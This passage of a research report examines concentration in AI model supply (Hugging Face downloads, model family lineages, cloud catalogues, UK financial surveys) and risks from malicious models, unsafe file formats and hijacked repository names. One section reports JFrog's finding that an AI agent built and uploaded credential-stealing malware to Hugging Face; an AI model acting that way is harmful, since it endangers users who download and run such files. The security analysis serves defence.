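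How downloads are counted matters because repackagers have a large share of them. In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, an account that converts other people's models into formats that run efficiently on personal computers. It had 16.4% of downloads, and over 22% together with two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community. An intruder who took over one of these accounts could tamper with copies of models from many developers. The ordinary count, which credits the account that uploaded the model, is the right one for measuring that risk, while crediting downloads to the original model is better for measuring the risk from flaws that derivatives inherit from it.

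Stalnaker and colleagues mapped about 760,000 models, linking each base model to its derivatives. Only 15.4% of the models named a base model, and 83.5% had no links at all. Among the rest, 150 models had at least 100 direct derivatives each. DistilBERT, a small language model, had the most, with 5,240. The median chain from an original model to its last descendant contained four models, and the longest contained 40. In 82.9% of chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so anyone who used that model also relied on at least one other publisher.

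The graph probably understates shared ancestry because many publishers leave the base-model field empty. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) presents a more recent graph, with about 61,000 base models and 653,000 derivatives. In it, 43.7% of all the models belong to one connected group. The largest group in the earlier graph held about 23% of the models that had any links. Some of this increase may reflect better record-keeping. The models in such a group also don't all share one ancestor, because a single merge of models from two families connects them.

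Qwen is now by far the most common ancestor among language models. According to Hugging Face's spring report, it has over 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen, and its developer, Alibaba, has more than Google and Meta combined. That would be between 17% and 31% of the 653,000 derivatives in the newer graph, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same models.

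New derivatives show a stronger lead. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT, and counted the derivatives that name one of them as a base. They left out repackaged copies for personal computers and derivatives with five downloads or fewer. The leading family has changed twice:

| Month | Leading family | Share of new derivatives |
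|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% |
| August 2024 | Meta's Llama | 44% |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |

A share of 69% gives an HHI of at least 0.48, far above the recent figures for the whole hub. Those wider figures include image, speech and embedding models, where other developers lead. Qwen's position may not last, since Mistral's share of new derivatives collapsed within a year or so of its peak. But a product built on a Mistral derivative in 2023 still descends from a Mistral model, and companies may still be running it.

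### Whether downloads reflect use

Lambert and Brand also found that by March 2026 the models they tracked had been downloaded 2.04 billion times in total, including 942 million downloads for the Qwen family and 476 million for Llama. In February, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as eight other major developers together. Small models account for many of Qwen's downloads. Six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had about as many downloads that month as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Among models with over 250 billion weights, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads, well ahead of Qwen.

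A download is only a request for a file, so download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Automated tests inflate the counts, most of all for small models, while caches and private copies lower them. Lambert and Brand accept these limits, but say that every other source of usage data they have correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trends.

The reply is convincing for broad trends but much less so for individual developers. Its main check is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hosted models and counts the text they process. Among the open-weight models it reported, the Chinese share of text rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, which agrees with the downloads. However, OpenRouter ranks individual developers differently. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of that text and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, although Xiaomi had no comparable presence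 in the downloads. Meta's share had fallen to zero by August 2025, while it remained second in total downloads. OpenRouter is also a poor check because its data cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month. Longpre and colleagues rejected it because its customers and choice of models are unrepresentative.

Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the download data up to July 2025, but not from August onwards. Qwen overtook Llama in September, so unfiltered automated traffic may explain some of its later growth. That traffic can't explain Qwen's whole lead, because Qwen had become the main choice for new derivatives well before then, and making a derivative takes more deliberate effort than requesting a file.

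### Whether concentration is rising

The direction depends on the measure and the starting date:

| What is counted | Trend | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads by model, cleaned | Fell until 2024, rose in 2025 | Good data, but they end in August 2025 and leave out older models |
| Downloads by developer, cleaned | The same, with the HHI still far below its 2021 level | As above |
| Downloads by country, cleaned | The same | Weaker, because over half of recent downloads belong to no country |
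| Share of downloads that the most popular 1.5% of repositories receive | Unknown | No earlier figure uses the same method |
| Qwen's downloads compared with those of eight rivals | Rose from 1.4 times to 2.2 times between December 2025 and February 2026 | Raw counts, and a major Qwen release fell in February |
| Leading family's share of new derivatives | Fell from 57% to 44%, then rose to 69% | Fairly good, but only for language models |
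| Largest connected group of models | Rose from about 23% to 43.7% | Better record-keeping may account for part of it |

Concentration has probably risen since 2024, most clearly in the choice of base models for new language models. The evidence that it has passed its 2021 level is weak, and concentration among individual developers across the whole hub almost certainly had not passed that level by 2025.

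### Other hubs

All of these figures come from Hugging Face, but some developers get open-weight models elsewhere. Lambert and Brand say that ModelScope, the hub Alibaba runs in China, may carry meaningful traffic, but they don't estimate how much. ModelScope's users are mostly Chinese, so Hugging Face's data may well understate the use of Qwen and other Chinese models.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own model registry. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined applications on GitHub that use models modified to no longer refuse requests. The description files of 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. One model family, Dolphin, powered 30% of the applications. The study attributes this mainly to Dolphin's default place in Ollama's registry, which lets a programmer install it with a single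 command. These applications are a narrow and unusual group, so the percentages are weak evidence about businesses like Marlpit. But the same convenience could steer other programmers to a few default models, and Hugging Face's download counts would not show it.

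## How concentrated the cloud catalogues and hosted models are

Hugging Face's download counts leave out hosted models, and the cloud companies publish nothing as detailed about which models their customers use. The best evidence comes from a survey of British financial firms, a competition inquiry and a security company's scans. It suggests that usage is heavily concentrated among a few cloud providers. Concentration among model developers is harder to measure, but it appears to be rising in British finance.

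### What the catalogues carry

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Model Garden offer many of the same models. All three have offered Anthropic's Claude models since November 2025, when Microsoft added them to Foundry. By the end of that year, all three also had open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. Each company also offered its own models, such as Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

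The three catalogues differed mainly in their exclusive models. At the end of 2025, only Microsoft's had OpenAI's leading GPT models, and only Google's had Gemini. This exclusivity depends on contracts between a few companies and can end suddenly, so it doesn't reliably predict what a customer can buy a year later.

The catalogues also draw on Hugging Face, the public hub, to different degrees. Microsoft copies thousands of the hub's models into Foundry, and Google lets customers launch models from it through Model Garden. Amazon runs a smaller selection in Bedrock, though customers can import certain types of weights, including those they downloaded from Hugging Face.

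The number of models in a catalogue doesn't show how widely customers spread their use, because 90% of the traffic could go to one model out of 10,000.

### The survey of British financial firms

The most useful figures on suppliers come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth such survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The survey had 196 respondents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that answered the full survey and describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

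Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters, so two banks could easily rate the same system differently. The previous survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), defined materiality as a rating of impact. Firms could base the rating on measures of size, such as the money or the number of customers involved, and on how important the system was to business decisions. They also had to consider the possible effect on their solvency and financial performance.

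Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the shares of the largest suppliers. The table compares them with those in the earlier surveys.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | – | 118 | 196 |
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
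| High-materiality share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Top three cloud providers | Somewhat over 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

In 2024, firms rated 16% of third-party systems as high-materiality, the same share as for all systems. By 2026, a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to get that rating. Third parties' share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53%, and firms reported more of these systems in total, so the number from third parties must have risen by more than half. Some of that growth may come from the larger number of respondents.

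Lewis Silkin reports that ten respondents had 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, so purchases by these few large firms alone could have changed the 53% figure substantially. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between the surveys, which makes small differences unreliable. Those changes probably don't fully explain the rise from 35% to 53%, but its exact size doesn't mean much.

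The third-party figures almost certainly understate dependence on other people's models. In the 2026 survey, 56% of systems were generative AI and 39% were third-party, so at least 17% of all systems were generative ones that firms counted as their own. Very few banks or insurers train a generative model from scratch, so most of these presumably run on somebody else's model. Marlpit could likewise call its search tool an in-house system, because its engineers wrote the software.

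The top-three shares are also easy to misread. In 2024 the Bank and the FCA asked each firm to list its three main providers of cloud services, models and data, then counted how often each provider appeared. If every firm sent 90% of its work to one company and 5% to each of the same two others, each company would get a third of the mentions, and the count would not show the first company's dominance. The 2026 figures also count relationships, but they cover providers of "model APIs" (services that a program calls over the network), while the 2024 figures cover model providers in general. The increase from 44% to 54% could therefore partly reflect the narrower category.

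Even so, these shares set a minimum for the HHI of the reported relationships. The index is at least 0.21 for cloud providers, where three account for 79%, and at least 0.10 for model providers, where three account for 54%.

### Cloud market shares

The companies that own the catalogues also lead the wider cloud market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the fullest official measurement of that market, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), which covers the UK and the European Economic Area. The report separates infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networks) from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications.

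The CMA publishes shares of supply as ranges. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of infrastructure, and Google had 5–10%. In platform services, Microsoft had 20–30%, AWS 10–20% and Google 5–10%. These ranges put the HHI between about 0.18 and 0.34 for infrastructure, equivalent to between three and six suppliers of equal size, and between about 0.05 and 0.18 for platform services.

The platform market looks more varied partly because many smaller companies sell platform services. But the CMA points out that those services rely on infrastructure, so a customer of a small platform company may still be using Microsoft's or Amazon's machines.

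The three companies' combined share of infrastructure is between 65% and 90%, which is consistent with the 79% in the financial survey. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated parts of all three, along with Oracle, as critical third parties, suppliers whose services underpin the British financial system.

These are shares of cloud services in general, and the shares of hosted models could be quite different. The CMA found in 2025 that selling access to AI models was still a fairly small part of the three companies' business, and that customers rarely chose a cloud for its AI. It expected both to change, and by now they probably have. If customers pick a cloud for other reasons and then use whatever models it offers, the concentration of the cloud market carries over to the catalogues.

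Customers also rarely move, with fewer than 1% switching cloud provider in a year, according to the CMA. Large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they generally still spend most of their money with one. The obstacles include egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, and differences in features and interfaces that force engineers to rework their software.

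The 2025 inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for their cloud businesses. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes how the CMA's board chose in March 2026 not to prioritise the cloud investigations. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*, it would instead keep pressing both companies on egress fees and on making their services work with rivals', and review progress after six months. In October, the CMA reported in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) that both companies had taken steps, and said it thought further action could improve customers' choice. That month it also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, but not for its cloud.

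### Orca's ranking of deployed models

Orca Security scans its customers' cloud accounts and ranks AI models by how common they are among organisations that have deployed any. OpenAI developed the ten most common models, and all ten run on Microsoft's cloud through Azure OpenAI. GPT-4o ranked first, at 37.6% of these organisations, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 34.7%. Three of the ten were embedding models.

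The result is weak evidence of which models companies use most. Orca acknowledges that its data reflect deployments through Azure OpenAI, and that Claude, which many companies use through Anthropic's own service or Amazon Bedrock, doesn't appear in the same way. This is probably because an Azure customer creates a named deployment for each OpenAI model, which a scanner can find in the customer's account, while a program that calls a model in Bedrock may not create anything similar for a scanner to find. A ranking built on Azure deployments would put OpenAI first almost regardless of how many companies used Claude.

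Orca calls Claude a major and growing part of the market, and cites a rise in exposed Anthropic keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the service. Among organisations that use Anthropic's software package, the share with at least one key in an unsafe place rose from 13% in Orca's 2024 report to 40% in its 2026 report. This is evidence of careless storage, but it doesn't show that more organisations use Claude, because the percentages only cover organisations that already use Anthropic's package.

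The ranking is better evidence about the variety of models used within Azure. In Orca's 2024 report, GPT-3.5 had a 79% share, more than twice GPT-4o's share now. A fault in one version, or its retirement, would therefore affect a smaller proportion of these customers than in 2024, though a fault in Azure OpenAI itself could still affect all of them.

### Nested dependence

A company that buys a model also depends on whatever its supplier depends on. Two firms can have different model developers but share a cloud, a region or a chip maker. Suppose there are four firms, each with one essential model:

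| Firm | Model developer | Where the firm buys the model | Cloud that runs it | Region | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | A | Cloud X's catalogue | X | Dublin | N |
| Insurer | B | Cloud X's catalogue | X | Dublin | N |
| Airline | C | Directly from the developer | X | Frankfurt | N |
| Retailer | D | Cloud Y's catalogue | Y | London | N |

Each of the four firms uses a different developer, so their HHI by developer is 0.25, the lowest possible for four firms. The index is 0.375 by region, 0.625 by cloud and 1 by chip maker. If developer A withdraws its model, only the bank loses its service. A power failure in Dublin stops the bank and the insurer. A faulty update to the system that checks logins across cloud X stops the bank, the insurer and the airline. A serious flaw in the software that drives N's chips could affect all four firms.

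The airline might not expect to be on that list, because its only contract is with developer C. If a regulator asked for its cloud provider, the airline might give no answer, or name an unrelated cloud that it uses for email. But the CMA found that the few customers renting cloud infrastructure with specialised AI chips were mostly AI developers, so a company that buys directly from a developer may still depend on the same clouds.

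A shared component can matter more than the reliability of each separate supplier. If each developer's service is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the bank's and insurer's models are both down 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. If both services also depend on a Dublin region that fails 0.1% of the time, and whose failures stop both services, their joint downtime rises to about 0.11%, or 9.6 hours a year. The region fails a tenth as often as either developer's service but causes about nine-tenths of the joint downtime. The same calculation applies to Marlpit's two chatbots, which share a region.

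Chips differ from the other layers because the four firms' models would keep running on installed chips if N stopped selling new ones tomorrow. Problems would arise when many customers needed extra capacity at once, for example to move away from a failed service. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among members of the advisory group, who thought that the concentrated supply of computing capacity and specialists could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used AI service is disrupted. They also named vendors' updates, often made at short notice, as a possible source of correlated risk.

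The software company Hasura has seven AI providers on its *List of Sub-processors*, which covers outside suppliers that may handle customers' data. The seven include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google, as well as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models. Customers can choose among three clouds for the part of the service that handles their data, but the list has only one cloud provider, Google, for the control plane, which manages the service.

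If that control plane failed, having seven AI providers might not help, depending on how much of the product can run without it. The list of suppliers doesn't show this, or how Hasura divides its traffic among the seven. But it does show why a count of AI suppliers is a poor measure of independence, since Google is both one of the seven and the host of the control plane.

Many firms know too little about their suppliers to draw up a table like the one above. In the 2026 financial survey, 77% of respondents reported deep technical knowledge of their in-house AI systems, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems. For high-materiality third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

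### Several models and several clouds

There is good evidence that organisations do not all depend on one model. Orca's percentages for the ten leading models add up to 264%, so an average organisation in that data has at least 2.6 of them. About 1.9 of these generate text and about 0.7 are embedding models. Of Orca's customers that use cloud AI, 55.3% run four or more kinds of AI service. The three big clouds all offer Claude, so a customer who wants that model need not depend on any particular cloud.

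How much protection this gives depends on how the models differ. A firm with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on Azure can switch to the other model if OpenAI retires one or a new version behaves badly. But the firm loses both if Azure OpenAI goes down or Microsoft suspends its account. All ten models in Orca's ranking come from the same developer and run on the same cloud, so the variety it records mostly protects against problems with individual models.

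A firm that uses models from two developers in one catalogue is better protected, because a flaw in one developer's training need not affect the other's model. But the firm still relies on one cloud company for logins, billing and machines. If both models run in the same region, it also has the problem that the bank and the insurer share in the example.

Using one model through two clouds, by contrast, protects against outages better than against flaws in the model. AWS runs its own copies of the models in Bedrock, so problems with a developer's own servers would not necessarily stop them, and a customer with Claude on both Bedrock and Foundry could probably keep using it during an outage at either. But a weakness that lets attackers bypass the model's safeguards would be present in both copies.

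Even when a second catalogue offers the same model, a customer can switch to it only with an account there, enough capacity, permission to send its data, and software already tested with the second service. In the 2026 financial survey, firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google in warning financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software. The German newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, in *Bank of England*, reports that a panel of experts convened by the Bank expects progress on making suppliers replaceable to lag behind the spread of AI. The panel includes staff from Amazon and Microsoft, whose employers have little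 commercial reason to exaggerate how hard it is to switch providers.

Software that makes switching easier can itself become a shared component. Many firms send their requests through a gateway, a program that connects their products to several models, so that engineers can change models in one place. If the gateway fails, those products lose access to every model behind it. LangChain, a family of software packages for building applications around language models, is another shared component. Orca found the core LangChain package in more than half of the organisations in its package data, and warns that a single vulnerability there could affect most AI agents in production.

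Embedding models are the hardest to diversify. OpenAI released better and cheaper replacements for text-embedding-ada-002 in January 2024, yet 29.1% of the organisations in Orca's ranking still had the old model more than two years later. Orca attributes this to the cost of reprocessing documents, a cost Marlpit would also face.

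## Malicious models and unsafe loading

When a company loads a downloaded model, the model's files may run code that a stranger wrote, with the same access as the program that loaded the model. On Marlpit's server, that code could read the law firms' documents and the key to the company's Amazon account. Researchers keep finding malicious models on Hugging Face, but confirmed cases make up a tiny share of the models there, and published reports seldom name a victim.

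### File formats that can carry code

Model weights are only numbers, but some file formats for storing them can also carry malicious code. Pickle, the format built into Python, can save almost any object in a program. It stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how attackers abuse this. They publish a model file with an extra instruction, for example one that sends passwords to another server. When a victim loads the model in the usual way, the instruction runs before the model has produced any output. Security researchers have warned about untrusted pickle files since 2011.

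The simplest safeguard is a file format that cannot contain executable code, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. It stores only the weight values, and independent auditors have examined it. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel pose an intermediate risk. They allow operations that an attacker could misuse in particular settings, but Kellas and colleagues know of no real attack that has used them.

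Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Many of these also held a Safetensors copy, and a program that loads that copy runs no hidden instructions. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle, as did over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Pickle's share may have fallen since then, though pickle downloads were still rising when the study ended.

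The main safeguard for a model that exists only as pickle is a restricted loader, which blocks calls to any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for developing models, has included one since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. The loader also blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained at least one model that it would not load, often because the model used a function from a reputable library such as NumPy. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

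Some programmers get around such refusals by switching off the restriction. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this whenever it loads its own models, one of which has been downloaded over a million times. Anyone who follows Flair's instructions therefore loses PyTorch's protection, probably without knowing it.

Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, is more flexible. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, and blocks the rest. In tests it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It did better than the alternatives they tested, but a company that couldn't load a fifth of its models would be tempted to switch this loader off too.

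### Code that comes with the weights

A model in a safe format may still come with code that runs when the model is loaded. Loading libraries contain the code for common architectures, but a model with a new design needs its own, which its publisher usually puts in the same repository. In Transformers, the user must allow this code to run by turning on the trust_remote_code option. If an attacker controls the repository and the user turns on the option, the attacker's code runs with all the privileges of the user's program. Users can protect themselves by leaving the option off or by reading the code before turning it on.

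*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories, or 1.74%. They include some important models, such as the widely downloaded DeepSeek-R1. The number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link such surges to major releases, which lead volunteers to publish thousands of derivatives. A weakness in the original model's code could spread to many of them.

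The option protects only people who understand it. Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought it merely let the library read information about the model. Others confused it with pinning.

Scanners are little help in checking the custom code that runs when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues tried four, including two that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in this code. The code may still be unsafe, because these scanners mainly examine model files and not the programs beside them. A general malware detector found at least one match in 7% of the repositories with custom code, but over 80% of the matches were for a pattern that identifies a 3D graphics format rather than malware.

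### The flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It has the same code-trust option, which is off by default. But until the spring of 2026, a malicious repository could run its code on a user's machine even with the option off.

In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) trace all the flaws to one design mistake. Diffusers checked whether a repository contained code that needed the user's permission, then loaded the files in a separate step without repeating the check, so any code the check had missed could run. One of the flaws depended on timing, because Diffusers fetched the configuration and the other files in separate requests. An attacker who changed the repository between those requests could get code past the check. Any one download was very unlikely to fall in that gap, but a popular repository has so many downloads that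 a few might. Machines that already had the files in their cache were safe from this flaw.

Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, reported two of the flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, and another programmer reported three related variants. Hugging Face fixed them all in version 0.38.0. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the release date as 1 May, while Zafran's timeline puts it a day earlier. Zafran didn't publish the full details until 27 July, so users had almost three months to update. They needed to update because even a user who had followed all the usual advice about the option was still exposed.

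Zaban and Shani report about 7 million downloads of the library a month, and The Hacker News reports 8.1 million for July 2026. Automated systems often reinstall the same package many times a day, so the number of organisations at risk must have been much smaller. Neither account describes an attack that used the flaws.

Zafran also found a similar timing flaw in Transformers, which far more language-model developers use. This flaw is less serious because it affects only users who have already allowed a repository's code to run, and Transformers prints a warning when the code changes. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

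### Imitated names

An attacker can bypass all these technical safeguards by persuading someone to run a malicious program. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its description copied OpenAI's almost exactly but told users to download the repository and start a script. On Windows machines, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

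Neither a safe file format nor the code-trust option would have helped, because victims ran the script themselves. They could have protected themselves by checking the publisher's name. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that it confirms only the publisher's identity, not that the files are safe.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formats typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The hub counts requests, so the download figure is almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer offers no estimate. HiddenLayer is the only source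 for these figures, which Infosecurity Magazine repeated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account. Five had "GGUF" in their names, after the file format that llama.cpp uses. They looked like volunteers' compressed copies of popular models, such as the one Marlpit uses.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, which is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. On 24 November the agent published what looked like a fine-tune of a small Llama model. The repository contained code to steal passwords and keys, and it had three ways to run that code: pickle files, a program beside the weights, and a template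 for formatting conversations. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers blocks the template, but the program beside the weights would still have run for anyone who turned on the code-trust option.

The agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware stole the operator's keys and published them on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a fake Mistral model. It had no weights, so scanners of model files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

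Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the repositories were imitation models. Nine were tests, and the other two, judging by their names, were for stolen data. The campaign's speed is more worrying than its size, because the agent produced two different attacks within a day. If agents can keep doing this with so little effort, malicious uploads could become much more frequent than scans have found so far.

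### Names that change hands

Some attackers may be able to take over a publisher's real name instead of imitating it. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the consequences in 2025. An attacker who registers the name can upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Any program that loads the model by name will then get the attacker's files the next time it downloads them, even though the program's owner has changed nothing.

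Suppose the university lab behind Marlpit's embedding model joins a larger institute, transfers the model to the institute's account and deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, so Marlpit's program keeps working and nobody thinks to edit it. If an attacker then registers the lab's old name, the redirect stops and the next server Marlpit sets up loads the attacker's model. A deletion without a transfer is easier to notice, because downloads fail until somebody registers the name.

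Two cloud catalogues had the same problem. Google's Vertex AI, which includes Model Garden, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry (since renamed) both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each catalogue, Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and deployed it as a customer would. Both times, the team gained access to the machine that ran the model. Google's was an isolated container with limited reach, but on Microsoft's the team obtained the permissions of the customer's deployment, which could serve as a first step into the rest of the customer's cloud account. A real attacker could have used this method against companies that had never visited Hugging Face.

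Google has scanned for such models every day since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks customers from deploying them. Microsoft keeps its own copies of models, which should also protect any model copied before its name changed hands. Other users remain exposed if they fetch models by name alone. Unit 42 found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, some well known, and on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists. Pinning a specific version prevents this attack because the attacker's repository doesn't contain that version.

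### How common malicious models are

Published counts differ greatly, mainly because some cover confirmed malware and others cover anything a scanner flags as suspicious. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites two counts of malicious models, from the detectors MalHug and ModelTracer. Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, published two more, one in January 2024 and one in *4M Models Scanned*.

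| Scan | What it covered | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | About 760,000 models | 91 malicious models | 0.012% |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 models | 14 malicious models | 0.11% |
| Protect AI, to January 2024 | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 models able to run code | About 0.8% |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with "unsafe/suspicious" issues | About 3.7% |

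Malicious models were rare in both scans, but their share was nine times as high in ModelTracer's (about one in 900) as in MalHug's. ModelTracer may detect more because it loads each model and records what the model does to the machine, but its sample was also much smaller and perhaps less typical.

Protect AI counted 3,354 models that used functions that could run code, as many harmless models do. But Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that the same 3,354 models "had malicious code". Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation says that code inside weight files is not always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that some models marked as dangerous on the hub are harmless, and that some malicious ones are not marked.

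False alarms are hard to avoid when malware is so rare. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. In a collection like MalHug's, it would flag the 91 malicious models and about 7,600 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right. Researchers usually test scanners on collections with a much higher share of malware, so published results can make a scanner's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. The collection in *DITTO* (2026), for example, has 92 malicious models and 959 harmless ones, and about 90% of the same scanner's warnings there would be right.

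Actual scanners do worse than this imaginary one on difficult files. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested three scanners on sets of files that included 50 harmless ones saved in an unusual way. Two of the scanners flagged all 50. The third, ModelScan, gave only correct verdicts, but it reached one on just 67 of 135 sets. JFrog (2025) says its own scanner removes over 96% of other scanners' false alarms on Hugging Face and found 25 malicious models the others had missed. JFrog sells that scanner, so both figures need independent confirmation.

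Scanners also miss malware, so the confirmed counts are minimums. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one of Hugging Face's scanners reports "No issue" for a file format it cannot read. Pradhan and colleagues built test models that, at least some of the time, evaded all ten scanners they tried.

A scanner can catch more disguised code by running each model in isolation and monitoring what it does, but this takes more computing. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) applied the method to 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs that spring. The researchers ran the models in five ready-made software environments because building the right one for each model would have taken too long.

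### What companies report

Survey answers suggest a bigger problem than the scans do. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, malware in public model and code repositories was the most cited source of AI-related breaches, at 35%. HiddenLayer's announcement does not make clear whether this is 35% of all respondents or of those who reported a breach.

The 35% is more likely to be a share of the smaller group than of all respondents. Since 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had had a breach, at most 69% could have known of one. If 35% of all respondents had blamed a public repository, they would be at least half of those that knew of a breach. That is hard to believe when researchers find so few malicious models.

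The category also includes code repositories, so some of these breaches may not have involved a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes attackers who spread malware through a JavaScript package and used Hugging Face only to store the malware and the stolen data. A victim of that attack could accurately attribute the breach to a public repository.

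However, 53% of respondents admitted withholding reports of breaches. Few companies have publicly said that a malicious model harmed them, but many might keep quiet if one had. The survey is reasonable evidence that such breaches happen, but a poor measure of how often they do.

### Popular models and shared libraries

Most of the malicious repositories that researchers describe are obscure or imitate something popular. A company can avoid nearly all of them by using only well-known models and checking that each comes from the right publisher's account. In this respect, concentration makes downloading safer. It also gives attackers a short list of names worth imitating, but a careful user can catch an imitation.

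Derivative models get less of this protection. OpenAI has one official account, but a company that wants a compressed Qwen model may have to choose among versions uploaded by several volunteers it knows nothing about. The five fake GGUF repositories targeted people making that choice.

A well-known name also doesn't protect users if an attacker takes over the publisher's account. Siddiq and colleagues include this scenario and note that users are more willing to allow code from a publisher they trust. None of the 2026 cases above worked this way, but if one had, the victims would have included careful users whom a publisher's good reputation normally protects.

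A flaw in a shared loading library affects careful and careless users alike, whichever publishers they prefer. Everyone who loaded models from the hub with an old version of Diffusers lacked a protection that they thought they had. To exploit the flaw, an attacker still needed them to load a repository that the attacker controlled. Few people would have loaded an obscure repository, but a malicious update to a popular one could have reached thousands of machines within hours, because programs fetch the latest version by default. The danger is therefore greatest when an attacker can exploit a library flaw and also controls popular repositories. An attacker might gain that control through a stolen account, an abandoned name or an intrusion into the hub like the one in July 2026.

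## An intrusion into the hub itself

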